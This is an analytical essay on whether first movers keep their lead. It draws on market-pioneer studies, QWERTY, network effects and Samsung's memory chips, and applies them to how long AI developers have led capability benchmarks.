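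Failed invasions mostly go unrecorded, which makes residents look weaker than they are. Researchers found a few quaggas at the outlet of Onondaga Lake in 1991 and again in spring 1992, but could find none that autumn. If no one had looked in those years, the takeover after 2007 would look like the result of the quaggas' first arrival. Even a recorded failure may be weak evidence of resistance. Zebra mussels were also rare in the lake until at least 1997, so they are unlikely to have kept the quaggas out. Four of the 18 lakes still have no quaggas, and the dates alone do not show whether the residents repelled them or none ever came.

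The effects of environmental change can look like those of competition. In Lake Michigan, algae growth near the shore declined in the 1980s after governments agreed to improve water quality. Burlakova and Karatayev link this decline to falling numbers of several native animals before zebra or quagga mussels arrived. Quaggas cope better with scarce food, so cleaner water may also have helped them against zebra mussels.

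Red squirrels have lived in Britain for 12,000 years, but *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* reports that they almost died out in Scotland in the 18th century, probably because of woodland destruction, a colder climate and possibly disease. People brought in replacements from England and Scandinavia between the 1770s and the 1870s, and reds reached their widest distribution in Britain only around 1900. In parts of Scotland, then, reds had been back for perhaps a century when greys began to spread in Britain. Measuring the reds' decline from their peak also makes the loss look larger than it would from most earlier dates.

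## Statistics on market pioneers across many industries

By the late 1980s, business researchers had substantial evidence that market pioneers usually kept a large lead. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database of companies' reports on their own business units. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) summarizes the main results. In a sample of 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. In a sample of 1,209 industrial businesses, the averages were 29%, 21% and 15%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* reports that more than 70% of the market leaders in PIMS were pioneers.

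ASSESSOR, a separate database of consumer brands, gave similar results. The second brand to enter a market won a share 71% as large as the pioneer's, and the third won a share 58% as large. *Order of Market Entry* (Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban, 1995) gives a rule that fits these figures, covering packaged consumer goods and some prescription drugs. Under this rule, a brand's share equals the pioneer's share divided by the square root of the brand's place in the order of entry. In a market with four brands, the pioneer would therefore have 36% and the last entrant 18%.

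### What the surveys missed

Surveys of existing firms leave out the pioneers that failed, so they overstate pioneers' average market share. This error is called survivor bias. If half of all pioneers fail and the rest hold 30% of their markets, a survey of the survivors will show an average share of 30%, when the average for all pioneers is 15%. The economist Amihai Glazer found this bias in a history of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976. The first newspaper lasted longer than the second in markets that succeeded, but across all markets, including those that failed, the two lasted equally long.

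PIMS also relied on firms to say whether they were pioneers, and 52% said they were, including several competitors in the same category. The definition encouraged this by counting any business that was "one of the pioneers" in developing its type of product. Usually a single employee answered, sometimes decades after the market began. Golder and Tellis suspect that successful firms come to think of themselves as pioneers after the real pioneers are gone.

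Golder and Tellis therefore used records from when each market was forming. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to trace 50 product categories. To illustrate the benefit, they cite a 1960s financial magazine that described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the great success story among restaurant chains. Most people today would guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

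In 14 of the 50 categories, such as soap and flour, the market was too old for anyone to identify the first seller, so Golder and Tellis computed results for the other 36. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it stopped selling in the category under the brand name it had entered with.

Of the 36 pioneers, 17 (47%) had failed. The average pioneer held 10% of its market, counting the failures as zero, and the survivors averaged 19%. The pioneers in PIMS held about 30%. Survivor bias explains roughly half of the difference between 10% and 30%, and the rest probably comes from surveys that labelled the wrong firms as pioneers.

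Only four pioneers (11%) still led their markets: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour television. Golder and Tellis think only Crisco clearly owed its position to being first. Coca-Cola began as one of thousands of patent medicines and originally contained cocaine, which may have helped bring customers back. Bell came to dominate telephones only after a patent settlement that required it to pay Western Union 20% of its revenues for 17 years.

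In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years. The mean was 12 years, because a few pioneers led for much longer than the rest. Among pioneers of durable goods, 67% failed, compared with 28% among pioneers of goods that people use up and buy again. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods, which makes the higher figure more relevant to AI.

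Golder and Tellis's choice of categories probably made pioneers look better than they are. Twelve categories came from a list of brands that had led for decades, and seven were ones that people associate with a famous pioneer. Even in those seven, the famous firm was sometimes a latecomer. Polaroid began selling instant cameras in 1947, but Dubroni had entered instant photography in 1864. Golder and Tellis also left out categories that never took off, where the pioneer presumably lost its money. In a later article on MarketingProfs, they report that extending the research to 66 markets gave the same overall picture.

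### Pioneers and early leaders

Across the same 36 categories, Golder and Tellis compare pioneers with early leaders, meaning the firms with the largest market share when a category began to grow quickly. The firms that did well were often early leaders, which entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
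| Still leading | 11% | 53% |
| Still leading, prewar categories | 15% | 60% |
| Still leading, postwar categories | 6% | 44% |

Light beer is a typical case. A New York brewer launched Trommer's Red Letter in 1961, 14 years before Miller Lite, which became the market leader. Similarly, Chux disposable nappies went on sale in 1950, 11 years before Pampers. According to Golder and Tellis, early leaders succeeded because they saw the potential for a mass market and committed large resources to it. In many categories, that spending may have started the rapid growth.

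The early leaders' average share of 28% is almost the same as the 29% that PIMS reported for pioneers. This is the main reason to suspect that the surveys mistook early leaders for pioneers.

However, the comparison somewhat favors early leaders. Pioneers are counted from the time they enter, whatever happens to them afterwards, while early leaders are counted only once they have beaten everyone else in the market at the time. For each early leader, a dozen other followers may have entered in the same years and disappeared, and the table leaves them out. A firm that waits for someone else to go first therefore cannot expect a failure rate as low as 8%. The early leaders' record is useful for judging how well a lead lasts once a market is growing, but it shows very little about whether it is better to enter late.

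### How long leaders stay in front

*Advertising Age* reported in 1983 that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 still led them. Golder and Tellis could trace 12 of these categories back to their pioneers, and Crisco was the only pioneer that still led. Gillette had entered the safety razor market 27 years after the first seller, and Wrigley had entered the chewing gum market 21 years after. So market leaders seemed to keep their lead very well, even when they had not been first.

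But those 25 brands were a selection too. According to Tuck School of Business' *Golder Wins Distinguished Scholar Award*, Peter Golder later found that the magazine had picked the 25 best cases from a 1923 book covering 100 categories. In his own comparison from 1923 to 1997, Golder found that only about 23% of leaders had kept first place, compared with the magazine's 76%. Thompson (2010), in *Golder's historical method in research in marketing*, describes this correction as one of the two main reasons Golder's article is important.

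The rate of decline is similar in newer data. Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, recorded the leaders of 125 categories in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. It took 12 to 52 years for half of the leaders to lose their position, depending on the era and type of product. Leaders lasted longest in food and household supplies, and less time in clothing and durable goods. They lost their positions considerably faster in recent eras than in earlier ones. In a Tuck School of Business interview, *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder expects leadership to last 11 to 16 years in mature markets and less for technology products.

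These leads look much safer over a single year. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 95% of leading brands keep first place from one year to the next. If every brand faced the same 5% risk every year, half would lose the lead within 14 years and only about 2% would still have it after 74. In fact, 23% kept it from 1923 to 1997, so some positions must have been much safer than average.

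A brand that loses the lead seldom gets it back. Of 500 leaders, 330 kept first place, and a former leader regained it in only 18 cases. Quarterly data from 2003 to 2008 suggest that the chance of recovery drops sharply after about nine months. Golder attributes this to shops, customers and the company's own managers shifting their support to growing brands. If investors and researchers similarly moved to whichever AI developer had just taken the lead, a leader could permanently lose its position after a brief lapse.

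### Where a market begins

Critics have objected to how Golder and Tellis drew some market boundaries, and the best-known dispute is over Xerox. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M had been selling its Thermofax copier since 1950. When Xerox launched its copier in 1959, *Business Week* noted that most of the 30 or so makers of copying machines were already selling to offices. Lieberman and Montgomery reply that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they argue was the market that mattered.

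Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the number that still led from four to five out of 36, or 14%. Redrawing every market in the same way could have a far larger effect. Golder and Tellis object to this because any leader can be called the pioneer of a category defined narrowly enough, so no evidence could count against pioneers. They also included five fairly narrow categories, among them light beer and liquid laundry detergent, and the pioneer lost the lead in all five.

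"The first advanced AI" can be defined to fit the outcome in the same way. It might mean the first system that can hold a conversation, the first that can do most office jobs or the first that can run AI research without help, and different developers could be first at each. Anyone who chooses the milestone after seeing who won will conclude that the first developer won, so forecasters have to name it beforehand.

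### Followers fail too

The surveys also leave out failed followers. If followers fail at least as often as pioneers, survivor bias makes both groups look too successful but doesn't make pioneers look better relative to followers.

In 2002, William Robinson and Sungwook Min compared 167 pioneers with 267 early followers in American markets for industrial goods. They found the firms in a national buying guide and followed them through successive editions. After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the early followers were still in the market. After ten years, the figures were 66% and 48%. These results are compatible with the 47% failure rate that Golder and Tellis found, since they followed pioneers for much longer than ten years. But they show that pioneers' failure rates need to be compared with those of early followers.

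In the PIMS data on industrial goods, surviving pioneers held an average of 29% of the market and surviving early followers 21%. If we apply the survival rates above and count failed firms as having zero share, the averages drop to roughly 19% and 10%. Including failures therefore lowers the pioneers' average share by a third, but raises the ratio of their share to the followers' from 1.4 to 1.9.

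VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, pooled earlier statistical tests to see which research methods affected the outcome. They found little sign that leaving out failed firms made a test more likely to find an advantage for pioneers. Tests that measured success by market share found an advantage much more often than tests that used profit or survival. Tests that avoided all the methods suspected of biasing the result found an advantage no more often than chance would produce.

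Much of the pioneers' survival advantage in industrial goods came from the years before any competitor entered. When Robinson and Min measured survival from the year the first follower arrived, the pioneers' lead in ten-year survival fell from 18 percentage points to 7, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A fuller analysis that controlled for firm size and industry type still found some advantage. Followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, which gave them time to learn from it before it became too strong.

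The sample is also limited to markets that lasted at least ten years, and its categories are narrow. The guide listed 128 kinds of lights alone, and many of the pioneers sold modest variations on existing products.

Pioneers' survival advantage appears to depend on how new the product is. Min's doctoral dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, found that 184 pioneers of incremental products survived significantly more often than 298 early followers, but found no significant advantage for 55 pioneers of really new products over 101 early followers. Kalyanaram and colleagues, reviewing research on several industries, also found no relation between order of entry and long-term survival, though they describe this as an initial finding.

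It is hard to say which group an advanced AI would belong to. If it arrived as the next model from a company that already sold similar ones, the figures for incremental products might be the better comparison. If it needed a new technical approach and created new uses, the more discouraging figures for really new products would fit better. Both sets of figures measure only survival, and a firm can survive for decades without leading its market.

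### Profits, and who chooses to go first

A pioneer that lost its market may still have made plenty of money first. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, Boulding and Christen (2003) looked at the profits of business units in the PIMS database. Pioneers earned more than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Customers continued to prefer the pioneers, but pioneers also had higher costs, which in the long run outweighed their extra sales.

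The reversal was an average, and some pioneers could avoid it. Boulding and Christen found that pioneers did better with patent protection, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives. Together, these conditions could make the profit advantage last. AI developers might have a strong market position, but patents have done little to stop rivals from building similar models, and large customers can test competing systems.

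A more basic problem is that firms choose when to enter, so pioneers may already be stronger than followers. Suppose that strong firms win 40% of a market and weak firms win 10%, regardless of when they enter. If two-thirds of pioneers are strong but only one-third of followers are, pioneers will average 30% and followers 20%. These averages are close to the PIMS figures, so a gap of that size could arise even if entering first gave no advantage.

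Researchers have tried to remove this effect by comparing firms that are alike in other ways. When Robinson and Fornell (1985) controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the pioneers' advantage in consumer goods disappeared. But these controls may remove part of the real advantage, since a pioneer's extra time to work on its product might be why the product is better. In 2023, Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok argued that the usual comparison of pioneers with followers cannot settle the matter, and proposed asking how the same firm would have done if it had not gone first (reported in UCLA Anderson Review).

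This selection effect limits what we can infer from an AI developer's success. If the leading developer has the best researchers and the most computing power, it might stay ahead because of them, and would have caught up quickly if it had started second. Its lead would then last only as long as those resources did, and a better-funded rival could overtake it without having to overcome any benefit of being first.

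### Rivals arrive sooner than they used to

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the first sellers of 46 major new products had the market to themselves. The average time before competitors began to enter fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

The gap between pioneers and early leaders narrowed as well, from 19 years in the prewar categories that Golder and Tellis studied to five years in the postwar ones. Firms that led at the time of the study had entered 26 years after the pioneer in prewar categories and 11 years after it in postwar ones. Part of the drop from 26 to 11 years is an illusion, because a product that first went on sale in 1975 could not, by 1990, have a leader that had entered 26 years later.

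A rival can enter a market without catching up to the pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from 2003 which found that followers now respond faster, but that this does not entirely cancel the pioneer's advantage. They also report that pioneers tend to gain more market share when they have longer before a competitor enters. If so, the fall in that time from 33 years to 3.4 has probably weakened the typical pioneer's advantage without eliminating it. None of these figures is recent enough to cover software that firms can distribute to millions of people in a day.

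Recent research has mostly shifted from whether pioneers win to when a firm should enter a market. *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) models firms that want to enter before their rivals but can also learn by watching them. In the model, a firm at first does better by moving early, and later by letting a rival move. Other researchers have found that entering during a particular window of opportunity gives a firm an advantage more reliably than being first.

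Racing to enter a market first can also reduce the profits from entering it. Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues (2024), in *The timing and location of entry in growing markets*, model firms that choose when and where to enter. Fear that a rival will get there first makes these firms enter too early, when there are still too few customers, which lowers their profits. Data on petrol stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated places fit the model. AI developers might likewise lose much of the value of a lead by racing each other for it.

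Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He still thinks no one has solved the problem of how to account for pioneers that did not survive. He advises industry giants to follow quickly and small start-ups to go first, at least in some niche.

### Which record fits the first advanced AI

The argument for a decisive advantage concerns a developer that is ahead when growth takes off, which in business terms is an early leader. Golder and Tellis found that 53% of early leaders still led their markets at the time of the study. A developer that is merely first to sell a new kind of AI, while the AI's abilities and uses are still limited, is closer to a pioneer, and only 11% of pioneers still led. The ratio was larger in the postwar categories, where 44% of early leaders and 6% of pioneers still led.

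Using the wrong record could distort a forecast badly. Suppose a forecaster gives today's front-runner a 30% chance of being ahead when growth takes off. Multiplying this by the 53% figure for early leaders gives about a 16% chance that it will lead then and stay ahead. Treating it as an early leader already would give 53%, more than three times as much. Neither number is a serious estimate for AI, since both are based on the long-run fortunes of consumer brands, but the error would be similar with better numbers.

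The developer of the first advanced AI could also be both pioneer and early leader, if that AI can improve itself and rapid growth begins as soon as it exists. In the markets that Golder and Tellis studied, followers typically had years to see the pioneer's mistakes before the category grew, but an AI follower might have only months. The early leaders' record would then be the closer match, although even they held only 28% of their markets on average, far short of the power to control everyone else.

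The pioneers' poor record after several decades also doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, because the leader might need to stay ahead only briefly. In Bostrom's example, a six-month lead is enough. The median postwar pioneer led for five years, which would be long enough at the right time, but those years usually came too early. Golder and Tellis note that many categories had hardly any sales in the pioneer's first years at the top. Ampex sold the first video recorders in 1963 and concentrated on a specialist market, while Sony spent over 20 years developing a recorder that ordinary households would buy. Ampex's lead was of little use by the time those households were buying in large numbers.

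## Industry histories: standards, networks and successive generations of technology

Counts of winners and losers can show how often leaders last, but not why. Histories of single industries are better evidence of what keeps leaders in place or brings them down. Economists pick these cases because they are striking, so the cases don't show how often leads survive or end. Paul David, who told the best known of them, called his story "simply illustrative" and left open how much of the world works the same way.

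### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a keyboard still begins with Q, W, E, R, T and Y. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when struck in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranging its keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout.

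The QWERTY typewriter sold badly at first. It cost $125 during a depression, and there were probably not many more than 5,000 in the United States when the 1880s began. Some competing machines had no typebars to jam and used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It appeared in the late 1880s, and the first touch typists used Remington's layout. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

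To explain how such a small lead could matter, David compares the market to an urn that holds one ball for QWERTY and one for a rival. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. The first draw changes QWERTY's chance of winning the next draw from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each kind, a draw changes that chance by only half a percentage point. Early accidents therefore matter far more than later ones. If being common helps a layout enough, one kind of ball eventually makes up almost the whole urn, much as in Arthur's model.

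Remington's QWERTY layout lasted, but it did not protect the company from competition, because any manufacturer could copy it. An AI company could likewise set a standard that everyone still uses long after competitors have overtaken the company.

### Was QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

David went further and argued that the market had settled on an inferior layout. His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Its users held most of the world records for typing speed, and in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

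*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse, and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. The paper drew on typing experiments, ergonomics research and the record of competition between keyboards when QWERTY first became dominant. The Navy experiments are also weaker evidence than they appear. According to the website engineerguy, Dvorak himself wrote the Navy's report when he was the Navy's leading expert on efficient movement.

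*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) reports that Dvorak's layout was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY in the experiments Liebowitz and Margolis cite. A gain of that size may not justify retraining. If retraining takes a typist 100 hours, a layout that is 5% faster saves that much time after about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year in a full-time job. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about eight years. If the new layout were 30% faster, the full-time typist would make up the time in about two months.

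Laboratory evidence also favors the critics. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up small markets to see whether people would stay with an inferior product, and never found a case in which they did. But laboratory participants do not have years of training to lose by switching, so the experiment may be weak evidence about an office of skilled typists.

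The critics have weakened David's claim that the market chose badly more than his account of how a small lead became permanent. But if QWERTY was about as good as its rivals, its survival is not evidence that a head start can hold off a much better competitor. Like the early yeasts in nectar, QWERTY may have needed its head start only against roughly equal rivals.

### Network effects and the first firm

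*First in, First out?* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2004) found that stronger network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, even though such effects might seem to make a pioneer hard to dislodge. The study covered 45 office products and household durables, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each condition lengthens or shortens the time until a pioneer fails.

One possible reason is that a pioneer starts with hardly any network, so early buyers get little from the product, and some may wait to see which version others choose. If a follower then grows faster, the network effect that was expected to protect the pioneer draws customers to the follower instead.

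This average has important exceptions. Network effects helped pioneers survive longer when their products were more radical or technologically intensive, and they helped large pioneers more than small ones. They were less favorable to pioneers that already sold the previous kind of product. The first advanced AI would probably be radical and technologically intensive, and a large company would probably build it, but that company would almost certainly already be selling earlier AI models. The strength of its network effects is also unclear, because a system that can do a scientist's work would be useful even if it had only one customer.

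Wang, Chen and Xie (2009), in *Survival in Markets with Network Effects*, also studied 45 markets and found that the result depends on whether products are compatible with the previous generation and whether they are compatible with competing products of their own generation. Lieberman and Montgomery summarise the results for two combinations of these conditions.

| Works with the previous generation | Works with current rivals | As network effects get stronger |
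|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | pioneers' survival advantage grows |
| No | Yes | pioneers' survival advantage shrinks |

In the first case, pioneers had a disadvantage where network effects were extremely weak and an advantage where they were strong. This makes sense if a pioneer can draw on existing users from the start and followers cannot join its network. In the second case, the pioneer has to build a network from nothing, and its rivals can then share it.

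Colour television shows how incompatibility can hurt a pioneer. The American broadcaster CBS introduced a colour system, but existing black-and-white sets could not show its broadcasts, and its colour sets could not receive the programmes already on air. The system failed, and colour television took off only after RCA introduced a compatible one. Golder and Tellis count RCA as the pioneer, but if the market began with CBS's failed system, RCA is another successful follower.

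Even a very large network can lose its lead quickly. MySpace opened in 2003, and Facebook followed in 2004 as a site for students at a single university. By April 2008 the measurement company comScore counted about 115 million monthly visitors to each, and Facebook then pulled ahead. This was probably because people care who is on a network, not only how many users it has. A student whose classmates were all on Facebook gained little from millions of strangers on MySpace, and could join Facebook for free without leaving MySpace, so a later entrant could win users one small group at a time.

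The strength of network effects also depends on local conditions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Winner-take-all in International Markets?*, compared social platforms across countries. Network effects did more to sustain a successful platform where users had varied interests, probably because a large membership is more useful when people are looking for different things. Network effects did less where strong intellectual property laws restricted what users could share.

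### Samsung and the memory chip

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. Manufacturers introduce a new generation of chips every three or four years and have to replace much of their equipment each time. The leading company therefore has to defend its lead in every generation.

Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, describes how Japanese memory chip firms overtook American ones around 1980 and South Korean firms overtook the Japanese in the 1990s. Korean manufacturers sold their first DRAM chips only in 1984, but by 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

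Both times, the newcomers took a risk sooner than the leaders did. Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A larger wafer holds more chips, but making them without faults is harder. In the late 1970s, Japanese firms moved to 5-inch wafers more boldly than American firms did. Samsung later adopted 8-inch wafers across all its chip production when only IBM had done so.

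At normal prices, 8-inch equipment cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as 6-inch equipment and was 1.8 times as productive. That cut the cost of equipment for a given output by about 22%. But Samsung bought during a recession, when suppliers gave large discounts to customers willing to try new machines. It paid only 1.2 times as much, so it saved about a third.

The Japanese companies Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest DRAM makers, also made a bad technical choice. Memory cells no longer fitted on the flat surface of a chip, so manufacturers had to dig trenches for some of them or stack them upwards. Toshiba and NEC chose trenches, produced too many faulty chips and had to change methods partway through. Hitachi and Samsung chose stacking, and Hitachi briefly took the lead before Samsung passed it.

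The Japanese firms declined even though they had money to invest. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States effectively set a minimum price for DRAM and gave the firms an estimated $3–4 billion in unexpected profits. But they thought memory was becoming a cheap commodity, and they were investing heavily in other kinds of chips. The minimum price also gave Korean firms time to recover the cost of entering the market.

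Shin points out that theories of catching up are based mainly on latecomers that succeeded. A firm that bet on a new wafer size or chip design and went bankrupt would be as relevant as Samsung, but historians are less likely to write about it. Samsung's history therefore helps explain how a bold follower can win, but it isn't evidence that bold followers usually win.

### How one generation paid for the next

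Samsung's first chips depended on a great deal of money from outside the memory business, but once Samsung was ahead, the business could pay for itself. As Lieberman and Montgomery explain, Samsung was often first with a new generation of DRAM, so for a while it had most of the market and few competitors to force prices down. It used the high profits from those early months to develop the next generation, which let it be first again.

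Samsung was also good at manufacturing. Even before it took the lead, it brought the 16-megabit chip from development to mass production in two years, while the firms ahead of it needed three. When the industry later moved from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers, Samsung again bought equipment early and during a recession. The new equipment cut its costs for a given output by about 43%, compared with 26% at market prices.

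In the 2000s, the ability to manufacture mattered more than being first to invent in the market for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Toshiba was quicker to develop new generations of flash memory, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and became the market leader. An AI laboratory that builds the best system might similarly lose to one that can run many more copies of a slightly weaker system.

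Shin and Jang (2005), in *Creating First-Mover Advantages*, describe Samsung as having strengthened its technological lead in DRAM since 1992. But SK Hynix, another Korean company, passed Samsung in the first quarter of 2025, with 36% of DRAM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025). SK Hynix had 70% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI servers need in large amounts and which is unusually difficult to make.

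Samsung recovered within a year. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share*, reports that the second quarter of 2026 was Samsung's third in a row as the largest DRAM maker. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts Samsung's share of revenue in the third quarter at 37.8%, SK Hynix's at 28.7% and the American firm Micron's at 20.6%. SK Hynix's lead in high-bandwidth memory may not outlast the next generation either. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), reports that customers have responded well to Samsung's newest version and that Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027.

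So even in one of the clearest cases of a self-reinforcing lead, the leader has less than 40% of sales and two strong competitors, one of which has already overtaken it once.

### When the next generation needs something else

A leader's profits are less useful if the next generation of technology depends on different strengths. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer, which was much smaller and cheaper than room-sized mainframes. The company was highly successful until personal computers took over much of its market, and then it failed. Compaq, a personal computer maker, bought it in 1998.

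DEC had money, engineers and loyal customers, but these assets were most valuable for making better minicomputers. The first personal computers were too weak for most of its customers, so listening to those customers would have encouraged DEC to keep improving its minicomputers. By the time personal computers were good enough to replace minicomputers, other companies had years of experience making them cheaply.

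The management scholar Clayton Christensen made this pattern famous in 1997 with the history of disk drives. Leading suppliers of large drives for mainframes lost to newcomers that made smaller ones for minicomputers, and many of those newcomers lost in turn to makers of still smaller drives for desktop computers. Each new kind of drive initially stored too little for existing customers, but it improved by serving new ones who cared more about size and price.

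Old factories hold leaders back most in industries where major innovations are rare. In steel, a firm might use the same plant for decades, while a latecomer could start with the newest and largest equipment. Shin cites the historian David Landes's finding that around 1900 the biggest British steel mills produced only as much as the average mill in Westphalia, in Germany. Shin argues that a leader in memory chips has fewer built-in disadvantages than a leading steelmaker, partly because all memory makers have to re-equip so often that old factories are less of a burden.

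Replacing products often helps a leader only while each new system builds on the skills, data and computers that produced the last one. AI developers also replace their products often, so while that condition holds they seem more like Samsung than like British steelmakers. A leader in today's methods could be in DEC's position if the decisive advance came from a different approach that looked unpromising to the leader's best customers.

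### A head start spent waiting

A firm can also be right about the next generation of technology and still gain nothing from reaching it first. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (2010) studied several generations of lithography machines, which print chips, and found that this happened to manufacturers when the masks and light-sensitive coatings (resists) their machines needed were not ready in time.

Suppose the leader finishes its machine in year 1 and a follower finishes in year 3. The leader has two years without competition if a suitable resist is available in year 1, but only one if the resist arrives in year 2. If it arrives in year 4, both firms start selling at the same time. By then the leader has paid to support an unsaleable product for three years, and the follower has had time to study the design of the leader's machine.

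The same arithmetic could shorten an AI developer's useful lead. If its system designs a better chip two years before a rival's does, but no factory can make such chips until three years after the first design, the rival has not fallen behind in chips. The lead would matter immediately in work that needs only existing computers, such as writing software. So how much a developer gains from being first depends partly on which bottlenecks its AI can remove without waiting for anyone else.

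### What carries over to the next round

Samsung's history differs from DEC's mainly in how directly the gains from one generation helped to win the next. Suppose that each month of lead in one generation brings in enough money and experience to gain *k* months of lead in the next. A firm that starts six months ahead will be more than ten months ahead three generations later if *k* is 1.2, but only about three weeks ahead if *k* is 0.5. If a new technology makes the firm's experience worthless, *k* falls to zero for that generation, and even a lead of several years disappears.

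A firm can lose its lead even when its gains could carry over to the next generation of technology. The Japanese chipmakers had the profits and much of the right experience, but they put a large share of their money elsewhere, and two of them chose the wrong design. Samsung had to keep guessing correctly about which technology would come next. QWERTY lasted because typists' skills carried over from one machine to the next, whoever made it, so each generation of typewriters strengthened the layout's position but not Remington's.

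Samsung had to sell its chips and then spend the money on engineers and equipment to develop the next generation, whereas a developer whose AI can do AI research could put its newest system straight to work on the next one. But selling access to its best AI may help rivals do their own research, a problem Samsung did not have because its customers could not use memory chips to become better chipmakers. A developer that keeps the system to itself gives up some of the income that would pay for the next one.

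## How long AI developers have held a lead so far

The best AI model usually holds its lead for about seven weeks, far less than a generation of memory chips lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how long each language model led its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. The longest lead since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

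The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for GPT-4's long lead: the model was unusually far ahead when it came out, and competition has become much fiercer since.

### How the index compares models

The index assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

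score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50% on a test, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. If D is 150 and s is 0.2, a model at 145 should score 27% and a model at 155 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best fit the scores it has collected. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

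Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, one point equals a little under a month of progress.

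Some of the 17 changes were too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive, and by July GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0. The plausible range for each model ran from about 158 to about 170, so either could have been better. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

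### Models change places faster than companies do

By Epoch AI's release dates and scores, OpenAI held first place for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and the start of July 2026. Google took the lead twice, for about three weeks each time. The Decoder described the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", but it often passed from one OpenAI model to another. In 2025, for example, it passed from o3 to o3-pro, then to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5 Pro.

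A company can stay first by replacing its best model often enough, so the time a different company takes to match a model's score is a better measure of how long a head start lasts. Epoch AI's data give this delay for six of the leading models.

| Leading model | Released | First rival company to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Anthropic, with Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
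| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Google, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Google, with Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | OpenAI, with GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
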